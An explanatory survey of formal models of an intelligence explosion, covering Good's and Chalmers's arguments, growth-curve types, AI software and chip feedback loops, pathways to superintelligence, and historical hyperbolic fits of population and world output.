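# Formal models of an intelligence explosion and the problem of measuring progress toward it

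## What is an intelligence explosion, and what must a formal model of one contain?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines able to design better machines quickly push capability far beyond the human level. Each improvement would help to produce the next. Mathematicians described the idea in words in the 1950s and 1960s. Computer scientists were writing equations for it by the 1980s, and economists have recently rebuilt those equations using the tools of economic growth theory. The subject has become more pressing because AI systems now do much of the work of AI research.

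### The idea and its name

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". That remark concerned technology in general. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) supplied the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

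Later writers cite the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

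A machine better than people at design could, almost by definition, improve on people's designs. But it does not follow that rapid improvement would "unquestionably" come next, because each improvement might be smaller or harder to find than the last. Good gave no rate of improvement. The closest his essay comes is a guess that, if a machine of ordinary human ability could be built at all, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for twice the money.

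In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) linked von Neumann's term "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He thought this intelligence would produce still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". He also described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", a definition that is hard to use in a formal model.

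The word has since gathered other meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine of them in the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that speeds up its own improvement
- an intelligence explosion in Good's sense
- the arrival of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a shift to a new form of organisation
- a crisis due to growing complexity
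- the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve
- infinite progress in finite time

"Singularity" can mean an inflexion point, after which growth slows down, or infinite progress, in which growth has no ceiling, so two people who agree that one is coming may expect opposite things. One study that Sandberg reviews puts the inflexion point of physics at about 1925, so under the first meaning the singularity in that field happened about a century ago. Vinge's essay mixes several meanings, and Sandberg complains that many readers assume every version involves a mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

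For modelling, Sandberg keeps the meanings that concern the growth of technological or cognitive capability: accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the complexity crisis and, to some extent, the inflexion point. An equation can describe each of these. A prediction horizon is a limit on what people can know, and a shift to a new form of organisation remains mostly qualitative until somebody specifies the parts and how they interact. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible, though it appears in the mathematics all the time.

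*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. The paper, whose authors include researchers at universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, focuses on the software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software alone sustains the acceleration with a fixed stock of chips.

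### Four kinds of growth

People use "explosive" loosely for very different patterns of growth. These are easiest to tell apart by how long each successive doubling takes. The table gives these times in years, and every quantity in it takes one year to double for the first time.

| Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 512 | 1,023 |
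| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Double exponential | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 1.998 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. In double exponential growth, the percentage rises by the same amount with every doubling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage doubles whenever the quantity doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

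The bottom two rows, the double exponential and the hyperbola, both eventually outgrow any exponential. The double exponential would take about ten years to double a thousand times, and its value would still be finite at every later date. The hyperbola doubles a thousand times, or a million, in less than two years. Its value becomes infinite at exactly two years, and the formula gives no meaningful value for any later date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

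Hardly anyone reads that infinity as a forecast. In the table's hyperbola, the tenth doubling takes 17 hours and the twentieth takes one minute, but Chan and colleagues estimate that training a large AI model can take three months or more. Something outside the equation must therefore limit growth before it becomes infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord treats the singular date as a sign of where a model stops applying. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he adds that a hyperbola might hold only briefly and still describe an enormous range of capability. Sandberg similarly notes that physicists keep using theories of gravity even though the equations contain singularities.

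### The parts of a growth model

A formal model must specify a quantity that grows, the inputs that raise it, and how the quantity in turn affects those inputs. A toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Ord retells has all three. The growing quantity is computing speed, and the input is the labour of researchers. The researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, so when speed doubles, they work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series adds up to four years. This is the hyperbolic row of the table at half the pace.

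Solomonoff's model assumes that research never gets harder and that researchers need only computer time. Later models relax both assumptions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) begins with algorithmic efficiency, usually written A, as the quantity that grows. It is the computation needed at an earlier date to reach a given level of performance, divided by the computation needed now. The paper's simplest measure uses the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold, multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

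Better algorithms and more chips both raise capability. Modellers often combine them into a single quantity, effective compute, by multiplying physical computation by algorithmic efficiency. Ten times the computation, used ten times as efficiently, counts as a hundredfold increase. This assumes that an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this because past improvements have disproportionately benefited the largest training runs.

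Physical computation, or "compute", has three uses that a model needs to keep apart:

- Training compute goes into building a model.
- Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, including many trial models that no customer ever sees.
- Inference compute runs finished models, among them any that work as researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A breakthrough that greatly reduced the computation needed for final training runs would therefore leave most of the total unchanged, unless it also reduced the computation needed for experiments.

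Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find further improvements to the algorithms. Economists measure the strength of each link in this loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input while the other inputs stay the same. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency yields 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability yields 0.8% more new improvements, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any direct effect of existing knowledge on the search for new knowledge is added to this figure, and that effect may be negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

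Three more quantities recur in the models. The returns to research, r, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The elasticity of substitution, sigma, measures how easily one input replaces another. When sigma is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result, so a million AI researchers sharing a few chips for their experiments would spend most of their time waiting. Generation time is the time one pass round the loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. This differs from doubling time. In Ord's example, a loop that doubles its input in one second and a loop that quadruples its input in two seconds have the same doubling time, but the second takes twice as long to go round.

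### Three claims that writers run together

I. J. Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from the premise that machines could design machines. Cunningham and colleagues split this inference into separate claims, each of which can be judged true or false on its own evidence.

Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do every task in that research at least as well and as cheaply as people. This definition concerns ability, so a company might still keep its human researchers long after that point, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

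Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising while human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. These inputs must stay fixed because companies can also speed up progress without any feedback from AI, by buying more chips and hiring more people each year, and that acceleration ends when the money runs out.

The strongest claim is a finite-time singularity. Cunningham and colleagues call this an "intelligence explosion", whereas Chan and colleagues use the phrase for years of progress compressed into months. The two groups could therefore look at identical data and disagree about whether an explosion had occurred. The phrase is more useful as a broad name for Good's hypothesis, with "singularity" reserved for the mathematical concept.

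Fully automating research does not guarantee that progress accelerates. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress speeds up. The returns to research, r, are about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. In this simple setting, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

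Even returns above that line would not be enough if some other input ran short. Full automation removes the need for human labour but not the need for experiments, data and waiting time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, similarly warns that when systems modify their own methods of improvement, gains over a few generations do not show that the gains will compound.

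Full automation is not strictly necessary either. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour constant rather than setting it to zero, so the growth rate could in principle start to rise while people still do part of the work. Anyone who looks for acceleration only after full automation may therefore miss its start.

Acceleration also need not lead to a singularity. Double exponential growth accelerates for ever without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is the normal kind of outcome once a model allows for the time each round of improvement takes, because a singularity requires that time to shrink towards zero. Acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels already work at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. A burst of such gains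 could look like the beginning of an explosion but prove temporary.

### The need for a unit

Nobody can test these claims until the growing quantity has a unit. Algorithmic efficiency has one, since computation can be counted. But as Ord points out, a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour. It leaves out any increase in how intelligent each machine is. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what A should stand for.

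Researchers have several substitutes. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A capability index is a single score for each AI model, fitted statistically to its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Other measures apply to the research process rather than the AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes uplift as the productivity that people gain from AI tools; researcher uplift is the factor by which those tools multiply a researcher's effective output. The acceleration factor is the present pace of capability progress divided by the pace in an earlier reference period. It will often be smaller than researcher uplift, because a researcher who works four times as fast still has to wait for experiments.

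The choice among these measures affects the shape of the curve, and therefore the conclusion drawn from it. Taking the logarithm of every value in an exponential series produces a straight line, even though the thing measured hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Anyone fitting a growth model to these scores needs to know whether that point represents the same amount of improvement as a point between two much weaker models. If it doesn't, the scores can curve upward or flatten out while the models improve at a steady pace.

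## By which technological paths could it happen?

I. J. Good's argument was about machines, but parts of it might apply to anything that can improve its successors. In 2014 a member of an online reading group replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's passage, so that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and asked whether the argument still worked. On the discussion page, *SRG 4*, one reader thought it worked about as well as the original. Another objected that even a brilliant person lacks the time to master every field. A third imagined a wasp that outclasses all other wasps but still cannot build a simple computer, let alone a cleverer creature. Whether improvements lead to further improvements depends on what improves, how that helps with the next improvement, and how long each round takes, all of which differ greatly between technologies.

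### Five routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed four routes in 1993: intelligent computers, large computer networks together with their users, close links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the notes in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarise, lists five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

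On the AI path, the programs improve, and better programs do more of the research that produces the next ones. A round of improvement can be as short as the few months it takes to train a new model. Computing power, data and the supply of good ideas limit progress.

Whole brain emulation would copy a human brain into a computer. Bostrom describes the procedure in an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the map of connections between neurons, and a supercomputer would run that map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. In 2014 Bostrom thought steady progress in existing technologies might make this possible by very roughly the middle of the century. The physicist Richard Jones considered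 it infeasible because he thought an emulation would have to simulate individual molecules. If it worked, the emulated people could design faster chips, which would make them think faster. Each round would take about as long as designing and building a new generation of computers.

Each round of biological enhancement takes much longer, because children must grow up before they can do research. The mildest version is to test several embryos during fertility treatment and choose the one with the most promising genes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the genetics of 2016 and 2017, puts the maximum gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at nine IQ points. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

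A laboratory could speed up embryo selection by turning the embryos' stem cells into eggs and sperm and breeding from those. It could then complete several generations of selection in a fraction of one childhood. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making those eggs and sperm as the main technical obstacle. Even if biologists overcame it, gains in intelligence would feed back into the method only when the resulting people were old enough to improve it.

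Vinge had high hopes for close links between people and computers, which he thought would probably be easier to achieve than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Bostrom disagreed about brain implants. They carry serious health risks, and eyes and ears already bring in information at a rate that is hard to beat. Even with faster input, the brain would probably remain a bottleneck. One brain also couldn't simply download knowledge from another, because each stores concepts in its own way. New implants would need surgery and medical trials, so each round of improvement would probably take years. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter added in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that if a human-computer hybrid did take off, the growth would be in its artificial part, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous.

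Networks and organisations improve when people communicate better, have better incentives or find better ways to pool what they know. A more capable society can then invent further improvements. These rounds have no fixed length. A company can change its rules in a week, while writing took centuries to spread. It's unclear how far the gains go. Hutter notes that an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he sees no clear link between the number of people who make a decision and its quality.

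The paths can help one another. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* shows this in a diagram, with arrows from enhanced people and better organisations to AI and brain emulation. Bostrom expected cleverer people to hasten the arrival of superhuman machines, and thought that partial success at emulation would probably lead to AI loosely modelled on the brain. Biological enhancement could therefore contribute a great deal to an intelligence explosion, even if it were too slow to drive one itself.

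### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument that critics can attack one premise at a time. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The premises are:

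1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

He supports the first premise with two arguments. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. A critic could reply that the mind depends on some non-physical process that no machine can reproduce, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck.

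The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, a more accurate emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. Developers built today's leading AI systems this way, so the premise is easier to defend now than it was in 2010.

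The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion. If each system can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, the sequence will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

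The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if intelligent systems are not especially good designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Researchers use growth models to try to measure these returns, which Chalmers has to assume.

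Chalmers also shows that the argument works without a general notion of intelligence. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. If programmers can write programs that program better than they do, and those programs can do the same, programming ability explodes. Scientific reasoning then improves too, but only to the extent that the two are linked. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for scientific reasoning than for happiness.

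### Speed and intelligence

Machines could come to think faster, in a speed explosion, or better, in an intelligence explosion. Chalmers treats the two as logically independent, though they would reinforce each other. He imagines machines that need two years of their own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each round would take half as much calendar time as the one before, so an infinite number of rounds would fit into four years, as in Solomonoff's model. After ten rounds the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

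Vinge doubted that speed alone could achieve much. He asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He called a mind of human quality that runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that strong superhumanity would be profoundly different. A researcher's mind run a thousand times faster is more promising than a dog's, because researchers can already improve computers at normal speed.

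To explore who would notice either kind of explosion, Hutter imagined a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world, with ordinary people watching from outside. If faster computers speed up the programs and their surroundings equally, the programs notice only that the outside world has slowed down. If the extra computing power is used to add more programs instead, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society as a whole might.

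People outside would at first see the programs speed up. They could record them and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually the activity might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information has no visible pattern. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside or outside.

This depends heavily on the virtual world being closed. AI companies give their models problems from the outside world, and people can often check an answer even if they can't follow how the model found it. For instance, a program can verify a formal mathematical proof no matter how fast the system that wrote it runs. Hutter's distinction is still useful for measurement, because answering faster and answering harder questions are different kinds of progress. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play is easy to learn, so extra speed doesn't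 improve it.

### Three feedback loops within AI

"AI" is too broad a category for a growth model, since AI can improve through better programs, better chips or more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a feedback loop for each. The last column of the table gives the paper's rough estimates of how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each loop could add to effective compute before reaching physical limits.

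| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model; less for later refinements | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies and their suppliers | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | All labour needed to build and run chip factories, including mining | Years to build new factories | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

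Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own staff at work. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and its experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production needs capable robots.

The loops lead to three types of explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs AI and robots to build more chips as well. The limits add up to 12, 18 and 23 orders of magnitude respectively, or about 32 if the machines could capture all of the sun's energy. According to Davidson and colleagues, major generations of language models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, have been about three orders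 of magnitude apart in recent years. A software explosion could therefore equal four such generations of progress.

The figure for software is much less certain than it appears in the table. It is based on the assumption that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ calculations to train, whereas a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Software could therefore improve by five orders of magnitude before it learns as efficiently as people do. The other seven orders of magnitude, more than half of the room for a software explosion, would require software that learns more efficiently than a brain. There is no working example of this to measure, and Davidson and colleagues describe the uncertainty as very wide.

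The chip figure has a firmer basis in physics because it comes from Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. But only about two of the six orders of magnitude can be achieved with the current type of chip.

How long any of this would take depends on whether progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues take the recent gain in algorithmic efficiency to be threefold a year, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude would take 25 years. They also consider it conceivable that effective compute could double every day or so. At one doubling a day, the same gain would take forty days. For chip production, they point out that a population of fruit flies, including their brains, can double in days. They concede that machines that make chips might need more time, since a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can.

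They think acceleration is about as likely as not from software alone, and more likely when the other feedback loops also operate. Doubling the number of robots roughly doubles the number they can build, even if they discover nothing new. Hutter had thought an explosion implausible with fixed computing power, even if algorithms improved. Since then, the 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency between 2019 and 2026 has shown how much software can contribute, but growing teams and chip stocks helped produce that rise.

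The slower loops could still matter after the software loop runs out. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude. Progress then depends on chip research and new factories. It resumes slowly but eventually becomes extremely fast. An observer during the lull could easily mistake it for the end of the explosion.

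### Four pathways beyond human-level AI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, examines how AI might advance from the level of a typical person to superintelligence. To count as superintelligent in the paper, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

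Their first pathway is scale. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending rises by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms improve by a factor of 3. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy of a system that can run today, more copies could run than there are people on Earth. It is less clear how much more capable the systems would be. But scale is the only one of the four pathways with a historical record that forecasters can fit a curve to.

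A paradigm change, such as a completely new architecture or training method, is nearly impossible to forecast. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning and longer memory as extensions of today's methods, so this path covers only sharper breaks from them. The next path is groups of AI agents that are jointly more capable than any member. This is Bostrom's path through networks, with AI systems in place of people, and it avoids some human limits. For example, an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee. But researchers do not yet know whether a group of near-identical agents gains anything beyond the ability to work in parallel.

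The fourth pathway is recursive improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three mechanisms. First, AI can improve its own code and hardware designs, which they compare to genetic evolution. Second, it can produce data, proofs and tools that make later systems more capable, which resembles human culture. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games while its underlying design stayed the same. Third, groups of agents can specialise, save resources and use them for further growth. Most growth models represent only the first mechanism in any detail, so they could fail to predict growth from a feedback loop that runs through data.

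Only recursive improvement is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, since the other pathways could lead to superintelligence without feedback from AI. Genewein and colleagues expect the pathways to run in parallel and speed one another up, so the distinction may be hard to see in practice.

The paths also face different obstacles. The cost of chips and energy could become a major bottleneck if progress depends on scale, but it might hardly matter if progress comes from better algorithms. Recursive improvement could stall if there is no reliable way to judge systems that are already better than people.

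Another possible obstacle is an "abstraction barrier", meaning that systems that learn from human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model whose training data contains only the science known before Newton, and they think it highly unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. They also list recent AI achievements, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Those results weaken the case for a barrier in mathematics, where a system can test ideas without a laboratory, although a new proof may still combine old concepts. Even if the barrier holds back each individual system, a large group of them might surpass the human level.

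### Different paths need different models

A model of embryo selection would track test scores across human generations, using data on genes and fertility treatment. A model of brain emulation would need data on microscope speed and computing prices. A model of the software loop would mainly track algorithmic efficiency, with research labour and experiments as the main inputs. A model of chip production would mainly track the number of chips, with inputs that include factories, robots, raw materials and energy. Modellers can't use one equation with a single growth rate for all of these paths unless they first show that the paths behave alike.

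Evidence about one path therefore often doesn't bear on the others. Some early forecasts relied on steady improvements in computer hardware. One that Chalmers cites, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, put the singularity in 2021. Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software, in which case even a perfect forecast of chip speeds would have given the wrong date. Similarly, proof that software research has steeply diminishing returns would count against a software explosion but not against a full-stack one, where sheer numbers of robots and factories could keep growth going.

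Measures that combine algorithms, hardware and spending can hide which of them is driving growth. The estimates in *From AGI to ASI* imply that effective compute would still have grown almost fourfold a year if algorithms had stopped improving, because of better hardware and higher spending. A test for a software explosion has to subtract that growth first.

Bostrom argued that having several paths makes eventual success more likely. A member of the reading group replied that the paths are not independent, which affects how their probabilities combine. For example, brain emulation and AI both need powerful computers, so a long halt in chip progress would set back both.

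## Does the long history of growth point to a singularity?

Long before there was much AI progress to measure, researchers fitted growth curves to all of human history. Several of these curves reach infinity in the first half of this century, and people who expect a singularity have often cited them. The curves describe population or economic output, so they are relevant to AI only if AI would restart or strengthen the process behind that growth.

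### A doomsday for world population

The most famous of these curves appeared in the journal Science. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that the opposite might hold for people, who can communicate and so cooperate against nature. In their model the growth rate rises as the population rises, and the best fit to the estimates was

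N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population multiplied by the number of years left always comes to about 190 billion.

The curve's typical error was only 7%. It reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, which was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, too wide to take the exact day seriously, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". The formula also breaks down for the distant past, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

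According to von Foerster and his colleagues, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula began to fail about a decade after they published it. The table compares the growth rates the formula implies with the actual rates from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Decade | Annual growth implied by the formula | Actual annual growth |
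|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |

By the 2010s the formula predicted population growth of about 9% a year, but the actual rate was little more than 1%. The formula's doomsday date has now passed, and the world's population is just over eight billion.

Total population stayed ahead of the formula long after the growth rate fell behind, because population had grown faster than the formula predicted until about 1970. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the total was still ahead in 1994, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the change for more than twenty years.

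### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the hyperbola. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster. Better technology then feeds more people. His simplest model has one equation for each half of this loop:

growth rate of A = g × N

N = c × A^(1/(1 − α))

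Here A is the overall level of technology, g is each person's research productivity, and c is a constant that depends on the income people need to survive. The number α is the percentage by which output rises when 1% more people work the same land. Kremer suggests it might be about two-thirds, in which case doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people. Together, the equations make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, as in von Foerster's formula.

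Kremer's figures broadly agree with this. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold, from 4 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2%. The rise had long interruptions, including the Mongol invasions and the Black Death.

Population and technology could both have accelerated for some other reason, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Modern countries are unsuitable for this comparison because ideas cross borders. Belgium, for example, is rich thanks to inventions made all over the world. He found that the isolated societies with larger initial populations later had faster growth in both technology and population. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve alone, though there are very few such societies.

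The result doesn't depend on the exact form of the first equation. In Kremer's simplest model, each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention adds a fixed amount instead, the growth rate of population rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the curve still reaches infinity at a definite date.

Kremer could also explain why the acceleration stopped. If population takes time to respond to better technology, incomes rise in the meantime. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children. More ideas then lead to higher incomes instead of more inventors, which breaks the feedback loop between population and technology.

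### Separate eras instead of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson thought the agricultural and industrial revolutions might be the main events in the history of growth, rather than small deviations from a smooth hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted three eras of steady exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era. The industrial era has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but in the model it takes over so gradually that it contributes more than the older economy only from 2020. That is why actual output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

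Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average. The best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors Hanson's model because it has more adjustable parameters, which almost always improves a fit.

If growth is hyperbolic, it should speed up as the economy gets larger, so a long slowdown is evidence against the hyperbolic model. In Hanson's model, the growth rate can stay steady for a long time and then jump. In each of the last two eras, the economy grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as in the era before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to two weeks. Hanson expected such a change within about a century, if faster growth is possible at all.

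A new era of faster growth might arrive with very little warning. In Hanson's illustration, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

This extrapolates from only two jumps, or three if the change from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters counts as one. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era. He also tested the model using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but his data show a 37-fold rise.

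### Adding chance to the curve

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) returned to a single curve but added random shocks. In this model, the growth rate tends to rise with world output, and the shocks push output up or down. Their effects last. A plague, for example, leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly.

Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the fitted model, the growth rate rises with about the 0.55 power of output, so it increases by nearly half whenever output doubles. He then ran the model many times from the same starting point. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not exploded by AD 5000.

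When Roodman started the model from 2019, the probability of never reaching infinite output was about one in 10⁶⁹, though he had hoped that chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a later version, still gives 2047.

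That range assumes the model has the right form, and Roodman found signs that it doesn't. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to one date and compared its predictions with the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 were lower than predicted. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model also implies an even chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of less than 4% a year.

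Other fits put the singularity at different dates. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* estimates 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy. Von Foerster's fit gives 2026 and Hanson's hyperbola gives 2004, so the dates span almost half a century, and two of them have passed.

Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and that instability could lead to decline as well as growth. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

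### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in modern economic statistics. His key question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, the technology built into capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (sigma) is 1.25, which means machines replace workers fairly easily. Capital takes a growing share of all income, and economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

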